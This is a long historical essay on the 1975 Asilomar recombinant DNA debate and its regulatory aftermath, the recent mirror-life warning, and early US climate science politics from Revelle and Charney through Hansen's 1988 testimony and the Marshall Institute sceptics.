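The international meeting took place at the same conference centre from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Berg had chosen the final list of scientists, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic. The group sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

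In his opening remarks, Baltimore ruled out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing. One of the organisers had approached Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had taught Mertz. Signer proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and was not invited. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting.

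Most participants also did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Berg knew, and according to work that Yi cites, he worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. When one of Cohen's co-authors asked him about the application at Asilomar, Cohen refused to talk about it.

The debate was technical and often bad-tempered. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted the most useful idea, "biological containment". Instead of relying only on walls and filters, researchers would breed bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists'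 resolve to show they could finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement.

Berg put the statement to a vote the next day as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. Anderson voted in favour, and explained years later that he had not had time to consider the issues and so could not be completely negative. The consensus was weak, but the statement was careful. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended that most work resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk, which would be strict at first and loosen as knowledge grew. They advised postponing a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. NIH's new committee met the day after the conference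 and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules.

### How the containment levels worked

NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed two kinds of barrier, so that one would still work if the other failed.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 added some precautions, such as avoiding procedures that release fine droplets. P3 required special cabinets and a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaked in rather than out. P4 was a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest known germs, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

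Biological containment had three levels. EK1 meant using *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades and that rarely settles in the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid enough that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

In a shotgun experiment, a biologist cut up all of an organism's DNA and cloned the pieces at random. For chicken DNA, the guidelines required P3 and EK2, because some of the pieces might contain a hidden virus or an unknown harmful gene. If the biologist first purified one gene to 99% and had evidence that it was harmless, the requirement could drop to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A shotgun experiment with monkey or human DNA needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. This amounted to a ban for most researchers, since few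 places had a P4 laboratory and nobody had an approved EK3 system.

The guidelines forbade some work outright, including cloning genes for the most powerful toxins and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. But they applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, according to a Congressional Research Service brief (1982), while private companies remained free to ignore them. NIH acknowledged in its impact statement that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because experience with the organisms was limited.

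### Cambridge and Congress

On the day NIH released the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearing, shows him telling the Harvard scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. Mark Ptashne of Harvard spoke for the research, and critics including Ruth Hubbard of Harvard and Jonathan King of MIT spoke against it. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and P4 work for three months, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended the halt into early 1977.

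The council also asked for a citizens' review board. Some people wanted it to combine supporters, opponents and neutral residents. The city manager rejected that plan in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) and appointed residents who were not involved in the research. After months of hearing evidence, the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with additional safeguards, and the council made this law in February 1977. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance, which made the decision unanimous. The National Library of Medicine's overview is therefore wrong to state that none of the federal, state and local proposals became law.

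The Cambridge board reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH's experts, although many biologists had expected lay people to panic, and its decision had much more public legitimacy. Clear local rules may well have reassured biotechnology companies, but the companies would have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. Cambridge Day therefore probably overstates the debate's effect in crediting it with leading to the city's biotechnology industry.

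Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, including private ones. A House bill from Representative Paul Rogers would have given the job to the health department. Several states considered laws too. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it after furious lobbying by Zinder and other biologists, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Zinder had urged colleagues three years earlier to have the guts to stop.

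The federal bills met the same kind of opposition. In June 1977, 137 scientists at the annual New Hampshire conference signed a letter warning Congress against needless restrictions, and the American Society for Microbiology coordinated a wider campaign. In September Cohen circulated the results of an experiment in which living bacteria had cut and rejoined DNA from another species. Opponents of the bills used it to argue that recombinant DNA already occurred in nature. Critics replied that Cohen had used artificial conditions, so it was unclear how often this happened outside the laboratory. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that month. A House committee approved a different version in 1978, but it never reached a floor vote.

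Some of the lobbying was for a federal law. Harvard wanted national standards that would override Cambridge's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, and disagreement over that clause helped stall the House bill. Still, the scientists' campaign was probably the main reason the bills failed. In the spring of 1977 the bills had powerful sponsors and public concern behind them, and the main change by the autumn was that senators had heard from many biologists.

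### Watson, Chargaff and Sinsheimer

Watson signed the 1974 letter but turned against it within a year. On the second day of Asilomar, he called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions a working group had just proposed. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. The question was fair, because most of the reassuring experiments had not yet been done. According to the history of science magazine Distillations, Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". In 1978 he wrote a piece titled *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*.

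Watson's main argument was that the danger was purely imaginary, whereas laboratories already worked with germs known to cause disease. He had not always been casual about risk. When a Yale scientist suggested at the 1973 meeting that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer, Watson objected that the dead could easily be people with no part in the research. But he also ran Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory that worked on tumour viruses and stood to lose from strict rules. He turned out to be right about the size of the risk, but in February 1975 he had little evidence that the other signatories lacked, so his reversal was closer to a good guess than a finding.

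Two equally distinguished scientists thought the guidelines were too weak. Erwin Chargaff of Columbia University had discovered the regularities in DNA's composition that helped Watson and Francis Crick work out its structure. In a letter to Science in June 1976, he objected to using a bacterium that lives in people and to leaving the decision to those who wanted to do the work. He wrote that Asilomar was probably the first time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". He worried most about irreversibility, because a country can stop testing bombs or close a reactor but cannot recall an organism that has begun to multiply in the wild.

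Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, had done important work on viral DNA. He attended Asilomar and thought the participants had considered only the foreseeable hazards. He argued that bacteria and higher organisms had evolved for more than a billion years with little exchange of genes, and that this separation might protect people in ways nobody understood. He wanted recombinant DNA research confined to a few maximum-security laboratories.

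Later research weakened Sinsheimer's argument. Genes move between distantly related species more often than biologists believed in 1975, as Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference*, so the barrier was never as complete as he supposed. Chargaff, however, was correct that a self-spreading mistake would be permanent and that the people drafting the rules had an interest in the outcome, but neither point showed how probable such a mistake was. The experiments of the next few years addressed that question.

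### The evidence that lowered the risk

The first reassuring results were already available at Asilomar. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had studied what happens when people swallow *E. coli* K-12, and concluded that the strain was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb this. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. A bacterium needs many traits at once to cause an epidemic, including the ability to survive in the gut, attach to its wall and spread to other people, and K-12 had lost several of them.

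Also in 1977, biologists discovered that the genes of animals and plants contain introns, stretches that a cell must cut out of the gene's working copy before making a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a stray animal gene from a shotgun experiment would usually do nothing in *E. coli*. This discovery undercut one of the main reasons for the strictest rules.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents, because even a tiny amount would make a mouse produce detectable antibodies. Working in a P4 laboratory, their team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The experiment was close to the one Pollack had stopped in 1971, but this time it was a deliberate test under containment. These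 mice did not become infected. Some purified preparations containing two linked copies of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

When the results came out in 1979, most biologists took them as proof that cloning a virus in bacteria made it safer. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in Nature that the few positive results deserved more attention, since they meant that viral DNA could sometimes get from a laboratory construct into an animal. The experiments also tested only one virus and only weakened bacteria. They were good evidence against the particular fear behind the moratorium, but weaker evidence about genes for toxins, which raised a different problem.

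NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978 and exempted many routine experiments over the next few years. In 1981 Baltimore and another biologist proposed making the rules voluntary. NIH's committee did not go that far, and in April 1982 the agency issued a much simpler version that remained compulsory for the researchers it funded. Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to the kind of accident the 1974 letter described.

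The letter was still accurate, despite that record. It had claimed only that the hazards were possible and unmeasured, and it had called for the research that later measured them. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered two kinds of experiment. The guidelines were a greater burden. A Harvard team racing to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory to find P4 facilities. But a few years of delay for some laboratories was reasonable, given that the danger might have been irreversible.

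### Caution, or a way to keep the law out?

Two historians of the controversy have criticised Asilomar, which people often cite as a model of responsible science, most recently for artificial intelligence. Sheldon Krimsky, in his 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy*, objected to how the organisers selected participants, limited the subjects, kept out the public and handled dissent. He suggested they could have sought nominations from experts in infectious disease and from groups concerned with workers' health, though he admitted they might then have lost control of the discussion. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that biologists turned a political question about who should control a powerful technology into a technical one about containment, which only they could answer. She also argued that the later expert meetings concentrated on the least likely danger, a K-12 epidemic, and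 passed over less dramatic risks to laboratory workers.

The timing counts against the idea that scientists called the moratorium itself to avoid legislation, since no lawmaker was threatening to regulate gene splicing in 1974. Saying nothing would have been a better way to avoid it, because the publicity the scientists sought led to the hearings and bills that they came to resent. They also asked a government agency to write the rules.

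Wright and Krimsky's case is stronger from Asilomar onwards. Lederberg warned there that the recommendations might turn into legislation, and the lawyers' session left the participants more determined to settle matters among themselves. By 1977 several of the signatories were lobbying against any law. Berg and his colleagues seem to have started out worried about the hazard and, as that concern faded, become more worried about Congress, though both concerns were sincere.

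Self-regulation also worked less well than its defenders implied. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they learned of the breach on 4 February, kept working with the clones for about another month, and eventually destroyed them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists it seemed "almost chic" not to know the rules. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the strictest requirements by building its genes from chemicals instead of taking them from human cells. This was legal and arguably safer. Still, voluntary restraint held best in 1974, when few people stood to make money by breaking it. Kennedy's commission would have covered the companies that NIH's rules did not.

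### The mirror life warning

The closest recent repeat of the Berg letter came in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life. Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed parts. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an explanatory essay, describes the threat as distant, and as avoidable only if enough people know about it.

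The fear is that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defence, and spread through soil and water with few predators. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and break up their proteins with enzymes that fit only the normal form. Viruses that kill bacteria also depend on fitting the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium would have trouble digesting most food, because the molecules in food are also handed, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness.

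Several of the 38 had been working toward mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up a project to build one after discussing the risks with immunologists and ecologists. The US National Science Foundation had awarded two related grants worth nearly $4 million in 2019, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. These scientists were arguing against their own research, as the signatories of 1974 had, but unlike the signatories they consulted disease specialists before going public and asked for more than a pause. They did not think any laboratory could contain a mirror bacterium reliably enough to justify making one.

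They also gave their warning much earlier in the technology's development. In 1974 a competent laboratory could have done the forbidden experiments within weeks, while a mirror bacterium is probably at least ten years away. That leaves time to write rules, but it also makes it easier to put off dealing with the danger. At a 2026 meeting in Geneva, diplomats and scientists were still asking when governments should step in on a technology whose risks GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) described as "serious in theory but distant in practice".

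Few scientists have defended making a mirror organism. They mainly disagree about how far short of one research should stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists fear that a broad ban would end harmless work. According to *Mirror Life* (2025), Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes in China, took up the question in Nature in September 2025, shortly before meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies on what limits to set. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, has also heard the worry that restrictions could be too broad, but he told The Biologist, for *Danger in the mirror*, that he was disappointed major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium.

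The objectors have a point about medicines, but they can't offer the kind of reassurance that Rowe and Martin did. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but they couldn't test a whole mirror bacterium in mice unless somebody made one first.

By late 2026, the official response was mostly advice. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", as the Carnegie Endowment reports. The Sloan Foundation, which is private, refused to fund attempts to create mirror organisms. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended,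 for the medium term, an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. It also convened a separate working group to draft policy recommendations. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urged American policymakers to work on legislation and treaties in parallel with other measures, because both take a long time.

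## Climate, 1957 to 1992: early warnings and eminent doubters

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation rising from the warmed ground, so adding more of it to the air warms the surface. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius predicted in 1896 that doubling the gas would warm the planet by 5 to 6 °C, but he expected this to take centuries, according to O'Donnell (2000), in *Of loaded dice and heated arguments*. Few people worried, and many scientists assumed that the oceans would absorb the extra gas. The belief that human activity might change a local climate but could hardly affect the whole planet's dates back to antiquity, according to Weart (2018), in *The Public and Climate*.

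In 1957 Roger Revelle, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess published an analysis of how seawater takes up carbon dioxide. Because of the way dissolved carbon compounds react, a 10% rise in carbon dioxide in the air adds only about 1% to the carbon in surface water. Much of the carbon dioxide people released by burning coal and oil would therefore stay in the atmosphere. Revelle told officials and journalists about the problem before he published, according to *Government* (2026), the American Institute of Physics' history of Washington's dealings with climate science. He also testified to Congress that severe climate shocks might come within a century.

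Revelle was in Washington to ask for more money for geophysics, so his warning helped his case. Charles David Keeling used some of that money to test the warning by measuring carbon dioxide in the air, and his readings rose year after year. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, told an assembly of scientists in 1957 that the gas might eventually melt the polar ice caps and flood low-lying land. He too had a stake, since he was promoting nuclear reactors as a replacement for coal and oil.

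In 1965 a panel of climate experts that included Revelle and Keeling told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide could cause "marked changes in climate" that no single country could control. The panel expected the amount in the air to rise by about 25% by 2000, but it rose by about 15%. The only remedy the panel discussed was to reflect more sunlight, for example by scattering bright particles over the sea, and it did not suggest burning less fuel. The warning reached the president as one item on a long list of environmental problems, with no proposal that he could have turned into law.

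### The Charney report

By the late 1970s the main scientific question was whether to trust the computer models that predicted warming. JASON, a group of physicists who usually advised the government on defence, had built a simple model of their own and found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2 to 3 °C. Climate specialists thought the model too crude. Rafe Pomerance, an environmental lobbyist, took one of its builders, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, around Washington to brief officials. President Carter's science adviser then asked the National Academy of Sciences for a judgement.

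The Academy gave the job to Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting. His panel estimated climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. One group's models gave about 2 °C and another's about 4 °C. The panel allowed half a degree of error on either side and arrived at a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C in the middle.

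Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the eventual rise is about S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the sensitivity, C the concentration and C₀ the starting concentration. Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and by 1988 it held about 350. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, that increase would eventually warm the planet by about 1 °C. But the oceans take decades to heat up, so only part of that warming had occurred by 1988. Charney's panel warned about this delay. In the foreword to the panel's report, Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, wrote that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

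The estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for the world's governments, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Charney's panel offered no view on what to do, and the JASON physicists had written that it was too early for far-reaching action. MacDonald went further than either group and openly called for a tax on carbon emissions. One official replied "Get back to me in forty-nine" when a scientist said that problems might develop in fifty years.

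### The 1983 report and the dispute over its chairman

In 1980 Congress voted to subsidise synthetic fuels made from coal, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. The same law required the Academy to study what the gas would do to the climate, the economy and society. The Academy chose William Nierenberg to chair the study. He was a nuclear physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, but he had also directed Scripps since 1965, helped Keeling keep his funding and co-written the JASON report.

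*Changing Climate*, which his committee published in October 1983, accepted that the world would warm. The committee expected carbon dioxide to reach 600 parts per million, a nominal doubling, around 2070, and the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century. Its members were "deeply concerned" and warned of trouble "in ways that we have barely imagined". But they thought the warming would probably fall in the lower part of Charney's range and leave time to adjust. In their view, farmers could adapt and people could move, since many already lived in every climatic zone. The committee described its attitude as "concern, but not panic" and recommended research and monitoring.

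Days earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had released a much more alarming report. The Reagan administration used the Academy's report to argue that the EPA was exaggerating. James Hansen, a NASA climate modeller, said the Academy's report "seemed to be aimed at damping concern".

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that scientists had been moving towards agreement on the need to act, and that Nierenberg, for political reasons, wrote a summary that favoured the committee's two economists and played down the fears of its physical scientists. His son, daughter and son-in-law replied in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010). They used the committee's minutes and letters to argue that the summary reflected what every member thought.

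The family had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their evidence was better. The Academy first put Nierenberg in charge of its carbon dioxide work in 1979, a year before Reagan's election. Economists took part because Congress had asked for a study of the economic effects. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, drafted most of the summary. A separate panel forecast lower warming from its analysis of the temperature record, and Revelle himself forecast the 70-centimetre rise in sea level. Most of the outside reviewers liked the draft. One objected that it should have done more to calm people, while the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg complained that it gave the impression of "let's cool it" and asked for a prominent endorsement of nuclear power. Even the EPA had concluded that no realistic policy would delay the warming much.

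Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the draft that the reviewers saw or the committee's response to their comments, and a lack of recorded dissent doesn't prove that everyone was happy with the tone. But the historians needed positive evidence that William Nierenberg had overruled his fellow committee members, and the reply shows that they had very little.

The American Institute of Physics makes a better criticism in its history, which is that the committee neglected Charney's warning about the oceans. If warming lags behind emissions, a government that waits for clear harm has already committed itself to more warming. An earlier Academy group, led by the economist Thomas Schelling and including both Revelle and Nierenberg, wrote in 1980 that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop". Scientists did learn quickly, but governments took much longer to act, and emissions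 kept rising. The committee's numbers were good, but its confidence that there would be time to respond was less justified.

### Hansen's testimony

Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, and Charney's range was based partly on his group's model. In 1981 he published a study showing that the world had warmed, and The New York Times put it on the front page. In response, the Department of Energy withdrew funding it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people.

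Hansen testified to Senate committees in 1986 and 1987 with little effect. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, compares those transcripts with the one from 1988. In 1986 Hansen began with how his model worked and heavily qualified his findings, and a confused senator had to ask him what the green on a map meant. When asked what he would do if he were king, Hansen said he would like to understand the problem better before ordering anything dramatic. The 1987 hearing took place on a rainy November day, and Hansen suggested to its chair, Senator Timothy Wirth, that people would pay more attention in summer.

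The next hearing was on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, with the temperature in Washington above 38 °C. This time Hansen started with three conclusions:

1. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since measurements began.
2. The warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
3. Hansen's simulations showed that the greenhouse effect was already large enough to start changing the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

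Hansen also said he was 99% confident, but people soon lost track of which claim he meant. He explains the calculation in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs (Hansen, 2021). Annual global temperatures typically differed from their 30-year average by 0.13 °C (the standard deviation). The world had warmed by about 0.4 °C in two decades, three times as much, and Hansen put the probability of such a large change happening by chance at less than 1%. The 99% therefore applied to the claim that the warming was a real trend. His confidence that greenhouse gases had caused it was a separate judgement, based on the match with his models and on other signs, such as a cooling stratosphere.

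One weakness of the calculation was that it compared the warming with fluctuations around a 30-year average, so it took little account of longer natural swings. Large, unexplained fluctuations over the previous century were part of the reason the 1983 committee had declined to say that anyone had detected greenhouse warming. On the morning of the hearing, a senior NASA scientist told a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would claim detection. Hansen, who was at the table finishing his testimony, replied that he knew one who was about to claim it.

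Hansen was right, but he was more confident than most specialists thought the evidence allowed. In 1990 the IPCC's scientists expected unequivocal detection to take a decade or more. In 1995 they found that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on climate, and by 2021 they had no doubt that people had warmed the planet.

The witnesses agreed that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect, but most news stories reported that Hansen had done so. He had added to the confusion by suggesting how warming might bring hot, dry weather to the Midwest and Southeast, although he later admitted that his model was too coarse to support that regional claim. Jerome Namias, the country's most respected long-range forecaster, was furious. Colleagues asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a meeting of the Academy, and he recalls refusing, partly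 because he feared that admitting a small flaw would cast doubt on the rest. Other researchers soon traced the drought mainly to unusual temperatures in the Pacific.

Hansen tried to correct the impression on television, using two large dice. One stood for the climate of 1951 to 1980 and had two of its six sides colored red for hot summers, while the other stood for the end of the century and had four. The dice were a good way to show that warming raises the odds of hot summers without causing any single one, but far more people had seen the first reports.

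### What the testimony changed

Hansen's 1988 testimony drew more press coverage than his earlier appearances. The Washington Post had run one article on his 1986 testimony and none on the next, and The New York Times had covered neither. In 1988 The Times put him on its front page, under the headline "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate". According to Besel, 38% of Americans polled in 1981 said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, and 79% did in a 1989 poll. The testimony explains only part of that increase, because the polls were eight years apart and the hot summer would have drawn attention to the subject without Hansen.

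Members of Congress had already introduced four bills mentioning global warming in 1987, and some were seriously studying a carbon tax before the summer of 1988. The number of climate bills reached a record later that year, and hearings peaked in 1989. None of the bills limited carbon dioxide, and the main climate law that followed, in 1990, organised research.

The testimony did not create the IPCC either, although O'Donnell connects the two. The World Meteorological Organization's executive council had approved the panel earlier that June, after more than a year of discussion. The Reagan administration had pushed for such a body. Some of its officials were worried about warming and expected an international assessment to build pressure for action, while those who were not worried distrusted independent scientists, wanted governments to supervise them and welcomed the delay.

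A stronger case for Hansen's influence comes from the following year. George H. W. Bush had promised during the 1988 campaign to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. Once Bush was in office, his chief of staff, John Sununu, opposed even a general treaty on climate. In May 1989 the White House budget office rewrote testimony Hansen was about to give at a Senate hearing. Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, recounts that the changes included a paragraph calling his findings "not … reliable predictions". He told Senator Al Gore, who was to chair the hearing, and suggested that Gore ask him about the paragraph in public. The Times ran the story on its front page on the morning of the hearing.

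Later that week the administration announced that it would support talks on a climate treaty. The speed of the reversal is good evidence that the embarrassment mattered, although the secretary of state and the head of the EPA had already been arguing for a treaty inside the government. The attempt to censor Hansen seems to have helped the treaty more than anything he said about the science that day. He had held up a tiny Christmas tree bulb to illustrate the extra heat from greenhouse gases, and he later heard that viewers wondered why people were so concerned.

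### The Marshall Institute and the White House

Sununu had a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and thought the oceans would absorb so much heat that warming would be negligible. Warren Washington, a leading climate modeller, explained that only the upper ocean matters over a few decades. Sununu asked for a climate model he could run on his desktop computer, and eventually got a simple one that let him choose how much heat went into the sea.

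He found support in a 1989 report that Nierenberg, Frederick Seitz and Robert Jastrow wrote for the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank they had set up in 1984 to defend Reagan's plan for missile defences. Seitz had helped to found solid-state physics and had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Jastrow, an astrophysicist, had founded the Goddard Institute, which Hansen now ran. The three argued that much of the century's warming had come before 1940, when emissions were still low, and that the sun was the more likely cause. They suggested that a weaker sun in the next century might cancel much of the greenhouse warming.

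The institute briefed White House staff on the report, and Sununu used it in arguments inside the administration. He was already a sceptic, so it probably did not change his mind. It was useful to him because three famous scientists had signed it, so he could say that scientists disagreed with one another instead of having to say that he disagreed with the climate specialists.

The argument about the sun was partly right about the warming before 1940, to which natural causes did contribute, but it was a poor basis for predicting later temperatures. Satellites had measured the sun's output since the late 1970s and found only small changes. Hansen calculated that the greenhouse gases added since 1958 were trapping an extra 1.1 watts per square metre, about four times the difference between the solar cycle's strongest and weakest points. Since the 1980s the sun's output has, if anything, declined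 slightly, while the planet has continued to warm.

Seitz had earned his eminence by studying the properties of solids. Nierenberg had a much better claim to be heard on climate, because he had run an oceanographic institution and chaired the Academy's study. That makes his change of position harder to explain. In 1983, after three years of work with specialists, he had endorsed a forecast of substantial warming, and nothing discovered in the next six years justified replacing it with an argument about the sun. Other physicists without training in climate, including Teller and the JASON group, had warned of warming. But the Academy had Charney's specialists examine the models before anyone relied on the JASON result, while the Marshall report went to the White House without any comparable check.

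According to the American Institute of Physics, a White House memorandum released by mistake proposed that the best way to deal with concern about warming was "to raise the many uncertainties". Companies that opposed regulation funded lobbying that also emphasised uncertainty. From about 1990 Republicans also brought sceptical scientists to hearings, mostly the same half-dozen each year. A viewer who saw one scientist on each side could not tell how many specialists agreed with each, and researchers have since tested whether telling people how many specialists agree changes their minds.

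Sununu left in late 1991, and the United States signed the climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under the convention, rich countries were to aim to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but there were no binding limits or penalties. American emissions continued to rise. The sceptics had probably helped the officials who wanted a weak treaty, though they had not stopped it.

### Revelle against Gore

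Gore had heard Revelle lecture at Harvard in 1968, when Keeling's curve covered only eight years, and often credited him with starting his interest in the subject. In 1992, when Gore published a book on the environment and ran for vice-president, his opponents began to quote Revelle against him.

In July 1988, three weeks after Hansen's testimony, Revelle wrote to Senator Wirth and Representative Jim Bates. He doubted that anyone could blame that summer's weather on the greenhouse effect, advised against arousing too much alarm, and thought scientists should wait at least ten years before making confident predictions. The letters are genuine and fit what he had said before. At a meeting in 1982 he had described the likely effects of carbon dioxide on rain-fed farming as beneficial. He thought people could adapt if the West Antarctic ice sheet took several hundred years to collapse, but worried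 about what would happen if it took less than a century.

The second item was an April 1991 article in *Cosmos*, a small magazine published by a Washington club. It carried the names of S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist and prominent sceptic, Revelle, and the energy engineer Chauncey Starr. They wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Revelle was seriously ill while Singer prepared the article, and died that July. Much of the text came from an article Singer had already published alone. Revelle had written "one to three degrees" in the margin of a draft that predicted less than 1 °C of warming in the next century, and the published version gave no figure.

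Justin Lancaster, who had worked with Revelle, accused Singer of pressing a sick Revelle into lending his name to the article. Singer sued Lancaster for libel. Lancaster retracted the accusation in a 1994 settlement but later withdrew the retraction. Revelle's daughter Carolyn wrote in The Washington Post that her father had remained deeply concerned and wanted action. Columnists still cited the article against Gore. In the vice-presidential debate of October 1992, James Stockdale, the running mate of independent candidate Ross Perot, asked Gore about his mentor's disagreement with him.

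The letters show that Revelle was more cautious than Hansen about what scientists could yet prove, but not that he thought warming was unimportant or opposed every measure against it. The article is weaker evidence of his opinions because nobody can establish how much of it he wrote or would have defended. Its political value depended on his reputation as a founder, and he was no longer alive to explain what he meant. Bill Clinton and Gore won the election, so the tactic did little visible damage.

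### How the 1988 projections turned out

Hansen's testimony drew on a paper that projected temperatures under three scenarios. In scenario A emissions grew faster every year, in B their growth slowed, and in C governments cut them so sharply that greenhouse gases stopped building up after 2000. In 1987 Hansen had told senators that B was the most plausible and that the world was probably heading somewhere between A and B. In 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels, a leading critic, showed Congress only scenario A, which made the projection look far less accurate than it was.

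In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2019), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested each projection in two ways, because a projection can fail if the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or if the modelers misjudged future emissions. They first compared the predicted warming with the observed warming. They then compared the predicted and observed ratios of warming to the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate.

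On the first test, scenario B projected about 50% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than occurred. On the second, it was consistent with the observations. Hansen's group had modelled the climate's response fairly well but overestimated future emissions, mainly of methane and of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Across 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, 10 were consistent with the observations on the first test and 14 on the second. Critics are right that Hansen predicted too much warming, but the error gives little support to the idea that carbon dioxide has a weak effect.

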